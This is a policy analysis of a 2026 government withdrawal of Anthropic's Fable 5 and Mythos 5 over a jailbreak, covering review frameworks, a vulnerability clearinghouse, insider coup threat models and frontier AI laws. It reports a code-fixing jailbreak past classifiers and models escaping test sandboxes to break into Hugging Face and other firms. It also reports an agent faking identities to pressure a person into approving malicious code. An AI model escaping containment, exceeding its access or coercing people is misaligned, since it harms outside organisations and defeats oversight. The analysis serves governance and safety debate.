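Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set these to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets some of them past the classifiers, which gains the user little. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and by the end of June nobody was known to have found one for Fable 5.

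Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon sells Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose some business if Anthropic withdrew them. The government learned of Amazon's report, though Anthropic does not say how.

Accounts of what happened next conflict, or are at least incomplete. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that the demand came after the launch and that it is unclear why Anthropic did not comply. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts mentions a request to pause.

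At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

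American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The directive therefore covered a German engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Berlin, and it expressly included Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover.

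Transformer infers that officials knew this would happen and wanted it, and the official's other remarks support that inference. The official said that the model had to stay "locked down", perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. That explanation has little to do with users' nationality.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", all of whom lost access to it, and Glasswing members lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to an older one if their software allowed it. Defenders lost their most capable tool but probably still had some access to AI that finds software flaws.

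### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic called the technique narrow. By its account, the user essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it, which is a routine task for defenders. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

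If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from a model that is free to download. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But they involve public models, so the government could easily have repeated them, and it is not known to have disputed them.

Officials still had some reason for alarm. Anthropic itself had warned in the spring against releasing a Mythos-class model without strong safeguards. When somebody got past the safeguards on such a model within days, officials could reasonably wonder what else it could be prompted to do. Weaker models gave the same answers, but that does not settle the concern, which is about what Fable 5 could do beyond them.

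Nobody had an agreed way to answer that question. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last, because asking a model to fix some code is not an obscure trick. With a scale like this, officials and the company could have argued about something more specific than whether the safeguards had failed.

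Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every developer. That seems right, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. But the government never stated its standard, so it is impossible to say whether it was the one Anthropic described.

### Getting the models back

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to export either model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated over access for its other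 partners.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the government needed to withdraw the model.

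Anthropic also made broader promises. It will give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and its staff will work alongside the government's testers. It will also tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic describes its promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is difficult to tell what the government demanded. The company promised much of what the June order had invited it to do voluntarily.

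In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce". Most of the detailed account comes from one party to the dispute. The government has not publicly explained who made the decision, what evidence it had besides Amazon's report, or what Anthropic would have had to do to get the models back sooner.

### OpenAI's turn

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke on 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

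OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview on 26 June. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. The request delayed general release by 13 days.

The two cases suggest that developers have a strong reason to cooperate early. OpenAI had been showing the government its model since before Anthropic's shutdown, and its customers had to wait for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost one they were already using. But Anthropic says it also worked with American officials, who helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the deadline for designing the voluntary process was not until 1 August.

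The GPT-5.6 case is also the best evidence that security was a real motive in June. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, yet it faced a similar restriction two weeks later. Axios' source said the government had acted because GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like". Hostility to Anthropic could still have been a reason for the harsher method used against it, especially as the Pentagon was defending its supply-chain designation of the company in court at the time.

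### The framework nobody outside may read

On 4 August, officials showed the completed or nearly completed framework to companies in Washington. The companies included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. The cyber tests and the threshold for covered models are classified, but the framework is not. An official quoted by The Next Web said that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

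People who attended the briefings have disclosed some of its contents. The table compares the order with what they told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

| Question | June order | Reported August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a threshold set by the NSA's director | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national-security risks, neither clearly defined |
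| Are open models included? | The order does not say | No, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release |
| How does the government protect a model during review? | Security and confidentiality rules, to be designed | Secure storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Who reviews it? | Several agencies | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government choose | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

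The exemption for open models matters more now than in August because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that appears to fall outside the framework, has since matched Mythos 5 in British tests. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models. Officials might persuade American companies to take part, but a voluntary American process would have little influence over a developer in Beijing.

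Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to volunteer. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that firms left out of the briefings will not submit their models because they know too little about the process. Fortune (2026) reports similar frustration among smaller AI companies. A small developer might reach the threshold without knowing it, but can ask the government whether its model is covered.

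Officials have also reduced what outsiders can learn from testing. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order.

In September the group Protect Democracy sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

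Two arrangements suggest that government review is happening. Google gave officials early access to a cyber model in July, and since October Anthropic and the government have jointly vetted applicants for Anthropic's most restricted tier. Outsiders cannot tell whether either arrangement follows the August framework or a separate understanding.

### Gold Eagle

The June order also gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models discover. An essay in CyberScoop noted in early July that they had missed the deadline, and warned that the clearinghouse might function "like a committee", collecting information and then stalling. The government announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in mid-July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already operating inside the Treasury Department, with help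 from the Pentagon and CISA.

Reports enter through VINCE, an existing online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports. The most important go to analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center, who can arrange disclosure with the maker of the affected software. Gold Eagle is then supposed to help deliver patches and advice to the organisations that need them.

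Many independent experts were unimpressed after the first month. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Reports could wait weeks or months for a person to review them. The same bottleneck slowed Anthropic's reports. Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

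Moussouris also pointed out that the clearinghouse can coordinate only people who choose to join. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have set up their own schemes. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, sees no need for a new federal scheme and would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had given the job of warning people about flaws. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found CISA missing from another White House AI project in October, although the agency helps run Gold Eagle.

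Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, was more positive about the government's ability to tell organisations about a serious flaw and what to do about it. The government also knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it could tell a water company which of several hundred patches to install first. A volunteer maintainer cannot give that advice, and neither can Anthropic, at least not with the same information.

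Gold Eagle is operating, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Public descriptions from August and September explain its purpose but give no figures for flaws handled or patches delivered. Moussouris wanted officials to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

The clearinghouse could also create a store of unpatched flaws. Moussouris called such a collection "a juicy target", since a thief could get everything in one place. The order gives the NSA's director a consulting role in setting up the clearinghouse, but does not state whether the NSA may use a reported flaw before the software's maker fixes it. A company that suspects the NSA might do so has a reason to withhold its best findings. Companies also had legal doubts. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* warned in September that a 2015 law protecting companies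 that share such information would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it.

### Licensing without a licence

When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would amount to compulsory approval. After the GPT-5.6 request, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said he had been right. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agrees with Ball, who says he is predisposed to sympathise with the administration.

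The description fits what happened to the two strongest American models of the summer. It may not fit the whole industry, because many less advanced developers are outside the framework and nobody has identified a penalty for skipping it. In some ways the arrangement is worse for a developer than licensing, since a real licence would give it some assurance that it may sell the product. Anthropic cooperated before launch and got no such assurance, and there is no sign that OpenAI's "green light" would prevent a later withdrawal.

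Even the critics mostly accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and the dispute is mainly about how it decides to do so. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should have this power, provided that it came from a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats the classified benchmark as a useful foundation for compulsory review because it would let officials measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

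The administration's best defence is urgency. If officials sincerely thought that Fable 5 could give attackers Mythos-class help, they could not wait months for Congress to pass a law. Urgency justifies acting first and explaining soon afterwards, but it does not explain why the administration was still withholding an unclassified framework three months after showing it to selected companies.

Ball attributes the June decision to officials having little time or expertise to assess a jailbreak, and to "a set of political prejudices" about the company. He thinks political leaders should decide how much risk the public will accept, and specialised bodies should judge whether a particular model exceeds it. The administration had also sent confusing signals before June. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-led the president's science council, had praised OpenAI for making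 GPT-5.5 widely available and contrasted this with Anthropic's caution.

The Center for American Progress worries more about deliberate abuse. Under secret rules, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. He could also delay one company's model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to notice because there is no published list of trusted partners.

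Just Security's essay, written before the withdrawal, argues that the order would strengthen both the White House and the leading AI companies. It calls this the "Chokepoint State", building on Farrell and Newman's work on networks. In such a state, the government controls access to something everyone needs and uses that control to reward allies and punish enemies. Leading companies would cooperate because Washington's approval would protect them from smaller rivals.

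Later events support part of this, since large companies saw the framework and many small ones did not. But the essay also predicted that courts would block any compulsory permit system that lacked a basis in law. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used an existing power to much the same effect, and Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of challenging that power in court. The essay predicted that the biggest companies would benefit, but one of them had just lost its best product for almost three weeks, and executives may find influence over officials less appealing when officials have this much power over their companies.

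The next similar order might affect fewer people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the directive, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If developers build these checks, a future directive could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans' access. Fewer American customers would then complain, and countries without a frontier developer would be easier to exclude.

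The directive also limited some of Anthropic's powers much more than others. For almost three weeks, the company could not decide who used Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it kept both models' trained parameters and its store of unpatched flaws. Ball writes that, by some accounts, Anthropic also stopped using the models internally because foreign employees might have had access. But the directive applied only to foreign nationals, so American staff could lawfully have kept running Mythos 5, and the government would have needed a different order to restrict Anthropic's own use of the model.

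## Whether a developer or its insiders could use the capability to seize or coerce power

The June directive still allowed Anthropic's American staff to use Mythos 5 inside the company, where they could run it without the safeguards that apply to customers. In the worst case, somebody in that position could use such a model to blackmail a government or help overthrow one. There is no evidence that anyone at an AI developer has planned this. Whether it is possible depends on how much of the work of seizing power a model can do and who would have to do the rest.

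### Why a coup needs so many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) makes the main argument, which is that AI could remove a check on seizing power. Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to depose the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the soldiers' and officials' jobs, those people could no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part.

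Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them, and about developers who build secretly loyal models that would pass safety tests and later serve one person. They also worry that a few insiders could have exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking. Restricted access to a Mythos-class model resembles this last danger, but only for hacking. Their paper is about AI that outperforms people in many fields at once, and a coup in 2026 would still need people in most roles.

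*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use their own models internally, describes a less dramatic possibility in which a government comes to rely on a company's AI for critical operations until the company has power that nobody planned to give it. The Pentagon was in a mild version of this position in February, when it would have needed months to remove Claude from its classified systems.

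### The smallest group that could disrupt a state

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people adapted the argument to models that are mainly good at hacking. Coups have succeeded with few troops when they were well timed and nobody blocked them. A handful of people with a Mythos-class model might cut off a government's communications on the night of a disputed election while their allies moved on the capital. Cutting off those communications would once have required a team of experienced hackers. On this view, people would still carry out the coup, but the model would reduce the number who have to be in on the plot.

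There is some evidence that AI can replace skilled hackers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The operators got it to cooperate by pretending they were testing defences. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work. Newer models are much better at attacking networks, but a plotter who relied on one would still want someone who could spot its mistakes.

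AI that can do hackers' work shrinks a plot most when the plot needs few people besides hackers. Suppose a group that only wants to disrupt a government's computers needs 20 hackers, and AI can do the work of 18 of them. The group shrinks from 20 people to two. A group that wants to take over the government might need the same 20 hackers plus 300 soldiers and officials, so it would shrink from 320 people to 302, or by about 6%. The argument that AI lets smaller groups succeed is therefore convincing about sabotage but much less so about seizing power, unless the disruption lets far fewer soldiers succeed.

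A developer or its insiders would be most likely to use cyber capability to seize or coerce power in a country where civilians have weak control over the army, the state has few experts, and essential services run on a few computer systems. The governments of such countries are also among the least likely to have a relationship with a frontier developer.

### Getting in and taking control

To use a flaw in a common operating system against a particular ministry or power station, an attacker has to reach a machine that has the flaw, get past other defences and find the system that matters, which may run unusual software. A Mythos-class model can speed this up and work on many targets at once. But it cannot reach a computer that isn't connected to anything, and it may lack information about how the operators run the site in practice.

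Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August that AI exploits existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet break into systems with sound basic security. Their claim looks a little too strong, because Mythos 5 has since taken over a simulated company that followed basic security advice. A government network that people are monitoring should be harder to take over.

Patching is a particular problem for plotters who have to strike on a certain day. Suppose a plan relies on five secret flaws, and each has a 12.7% chance of being found by somebody else within a year, the overall rate in Herr and colleagues' study. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that all five are still secret after a year is 0.873⁵, or about 51%. At the study's higher rate for Android, it is about 29%. Plotters with only a stolen list of flaws would therefore have trouble waiting for the right moment. The model itself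 would be more useful to them, because they could use it to look for replacements.

Breaking into systems is also different from governing. CrowdStrike's faulty update and the network fault that stopped American air departures were very disruptive, but neither gave anyone political authority. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by the military or other insiders of the state to remove its leader, and count it as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which examines how AI could undermine civilian control, uses this definition to argue that AI systems can contribute to a coup, but that coordination among them does not by itself make an event a coup.

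Probably the best objection to this argument is that seizing power requires people to occupy buildings and arrest ministers, which a software flaw can't do. The reply draws on Naunihal Singh's research on coups, which found that officers often choose a side by guessing what other officers will do. A few hours of disruption might be enough if plotters can make it look as though they have already won, or stop loyal commanders from talking to one another. But this helps only plotters who already have some armed units.

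A government can prepare by having several ways to recover. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this as a "hitting-set" problem, which means finding the smallest set that includes at least one necessary part of every recovery route. For example, a government might be able to restore its emergency communications in three ways:

- its own network, which needs the ministry's engineers and software from company A
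- a commercial backup, which needs a cloud provider and software from company A
- military radio, which needs the army's signals corps

To block all three routes, plotters could disable company A's software and win over the signals corps. If the radio also ran on that software, disabling it would be enough. Adding a fourth route that used the same software would not make their task harder. A Mythos-class model is most useful to plotters when every route shares some software, because they can attack that software instead of persuading people.

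### Making a threat and avoiding arrest

Blackmail requires less armed force than a coup, but the target has to believe the threat. A blackmailer can demonstrate a secret software flaw to make the threat credible, but doing so also helps the target find and patch the flaw. This is less of a problem for a blackmailer who has the model, because they can plausibly claim to know of more flaws or to be able to find them.

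The target also needs a reason to think that giving in will end the danger. The model makes this harder for the blackmailer to provide, because nobody can prove that they have forgotten a flaw or deleted every copy of a model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI could let people make commitments they cannot go back on, such as a promise to retaliate after an attack. That might make threats more believable, but it is a prediction about future systems.

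A threatened government could ask a rival developer to search its most important systems for the same flaws, or search them itself with an open-weight model only months behind. This would work less well if the blackmailer's model were far ahead or the government had only days to respond.

Officials may treat a company leniently without being threatened or asked if they know that they would struggle to replace its model, or that the company knows about flaws in their systems. This seems much more likely than blackmail, and it is harder to prevent because the company need not break any law.

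AI could reduce the number of people who need to know about a plot, making it easier to keep secret. But running a large model requires data-centre chips and normally leaves records, and colleagues may notice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that better surveillance could help expose a group plotting a coup, so investigators would gain from AI too.

AI does very little to protect anyone from arrest. Police could arrest a developer's executives, and the authorities could cut off electricity to its data centres. In June, the US government also showed that it could stop a company's sales with a letter. Police may act only after the damage is done, and some attackers live under the protection of a hostile state. These are good reasons to worry about a foreign thief, but weaker reasons to worry about a company with offices in San Francisco. Law enforcement would not help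 if the plotters already commanded the police.

### The intrusions of July and August 2026

In summer 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In the best documented case, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards while measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable model that only its staff could use. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The internal model carried out much of the activity.

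Hugging Face reported a break-in the week before OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The models apparently targeted Hugging Face for information they needed to complete a task (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, ABC News). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*).

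Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in testing, as CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reports. On 5 August, Meta said that Irregular, a company it had hired for testing, had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular told the Associated Press that the incident involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed.

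The British government's AI Security Institute also had an incident that week, when an AI agent it was testing created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. This looks more like coercion than anything in the developers' disclosures, but nobody at the institute had asked the agent to do it. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

These cases show that models can get into real organisations' systems without anyone's permission. The models gained no lasting control over the organisations, however, and the cases are not evidence that a developer wanted to coerce anybody. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that talk of models going "rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests.

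OpenAI's slow response to warning signs is more relevant to the danger from insiders, because a company that did not stop activity it had already seen might also fail to stop an employee who hid what they were doing. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

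The incident is a weak test of law enforcement because the public does not know whether the FBI investigated it. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

### Company, faction, thief or government

The danger depends heavily on who is using the model, because each possible user would start with different resources.

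| Who uses the model | What they would have | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| The company, acting openly | The newest model, experts, money and chips | Armed force, legal authority and probably its staff's support |
| A faction inside the company | The model and perhaps a list of unreported flaws | Armed force and colleagues' trust if discovered |
| A thief | A copy that nobody can switch off | Later models and perhaps enough chips |
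| A government that commandeers it | An army, police, legal powers and official secrecy | A model of its own, until it takes one |

In 2026, a developer that openly threatened a government would almost certainly fail. It would lose its customers, many of its employees and probably its freedom to operate.

Insiders could do serious harm without seizing power. An employee might notice a valuable flaw among thousands of findings, leave it out of the records and sell it. Anthropic's public ledger would not reveal the omission. The buyer might use the flaw to break into a ministry's network and keep access for years. This is more plausible than a coup by AI researchers, since one dishonest person could do it.

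A thief working for a hostile state could have skilled hackers, plenty of chips and protection from arrest. That state could use the stolen model to spy on or threaten other countries, as states already do with other tools.

A government that commandeered a model would be the most dangerous of the four, because it has armed force and authority that the others lack. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on Milan Svolik's work on why rulers need and fear their security forces. AI could make a ruler's state more capable, but it would make the ruler depend on whoever supplies the model.

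A supplier could then refuse to help, as the soldiers in Moscow did. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a "veto" over the military. A private company's power to refuse is troubling when an elected government is acting lawfully, but it is useful against a leader who is trying to escape the law. It offers limited protection, because a government can threaten to compel the supplier or turn to a competitor, as the Pentagon did in February.

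### Safeguards on internal use

Developers put many of their safeguards between a model and its customers, so an employee may face fewer. OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. An obvious improvement is to run the same checks on internal work unless there is a specific reason to turn them off.

Logging would record who ran a powerful model and what they asked it to do. It would deter insiders only if they could not edit the records and someone independent reviewed them. Reviewers also need the authority to stop a run, as OpenAI's experience in May suggests. OpenAI now plans closer monitoring, including of the reasoning its models write out as they work, and a central process for responding to incidents.

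Another proposal is to require a second person's approval before anyone runs a model without safeguards. Suppose 200 employees can do this alone, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of misusing the model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them misuses it that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If each request also needs approval from a randomly chosen colleague who is equally unlikely to be dishonest, the risk falls to roughly 0.02%, assuming honest approvers always spot a bad request.

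The calculation fails if the plotters choose their own approver or include the chief executive. Approvers therefore should not report to the person making the request, and senior managers should need approval like everybody else. This would slow some legitimate research, but a company could limit the delay by requiring approval only for a few activities, such as attacking live systems, copying a model's parameters or removing its safeguards.

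Davidson and colleagues propose that developers enforce internal rules against misuse, and they call for audits for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their most capable systems with several other parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. Sharing would make a coup by insiders harder, but each extra party is another place where somebody could steal or misuse the model. For a Mythos-class model, giving a few independent bodies supervised access would probably provide most of this benefit with less risk.

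Training a model to refuse to help with a coup would restore some of the resistance that human staff provide. But the spies who used Claude in 2025 got around its training by lying about their purpose, and insiders may be able to retrain a model or use a version without the refusals.

None of these measures would do much against a government that took control of the whole company, because it could replace the approvers and the people who read the logs. Even against ordinary insiders, the measures mostly depend on what the developer chooses to do. Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how developers deploy their models. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for the Hugging Face break-in.

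## Laws and bills that would bind developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws for frontier developers, though New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027. Congress has passed none of the three serious bills before it. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with public releases in mind, but a developer can collect unpatched flaws, or run a model without its safeguards, long before it releases anything.

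### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But as Just Security points out, the law does not let officials halt a release or demand particular safeguards, so companies largely set their own limits.

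The law's definitions leave gaps. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack by an employee who chose the targets and supervised the model might therefore fall outside the definition.

The laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definitions in California and New York require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or lost property. If a thief copied a Mythos-class model but had not yet caused harm with it, the developer might have no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might not qualify either. The definitions also cover a model that deceives its developer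 to escape controls.

SB 53 covers internal use in one respect. Large developers must regularly send the state their own summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also applies to developers with revenue over $500 million, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, the first required by any state. Audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may catch a company breaking its own framework, but a company whose framework promises very little could presumably pass.

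*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks of this kind. How officials apply the first laws may matter as much as their wording. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### The EU AI Act

As written, the EU's AI Act is stronger. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

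These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not these duties. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine it for refusing.

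Before enforcement began, Just Security criticized the Act mainly for being vague. Neither the law nor its accompanying guidance specifies how far a developer must reduce a cyber risk or how to measure the reduction. A company can choose a convenient standard until the Commission objects, and then has little basis for predicting what the Commission would accept.

The Act also focuses on models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

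### The FRONTIER Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the structure that the three federal bills share. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. The most detailed public account of any of the bills is the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which explains the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill.

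The July version covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later substantial modifications, and adds duties as companies get bigger:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any developer above the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and have an audit each year |
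| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models as well as its releases. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. An outside assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

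The theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone has been hurt, and so does losing control of a model. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill would also have given Anthropic protections it lacked in the June dispute over Fable 5. Its emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its basis and what the company must do to get it lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

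Under the bill, a final order based on Amazon's jailbreak alone would have been hard to defend if Anthropic's tests were right. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", and in those tests a free Chinese model found the same flaws. But officials could have issued a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and the real shutdown lasted less than three weeks. They might also have kept using export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners.

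The "publicly available" test gets harder to meet whenever an open-weight model catches up. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid pointless restrictions, but it also means that the emergency power over any one capability may last only months.

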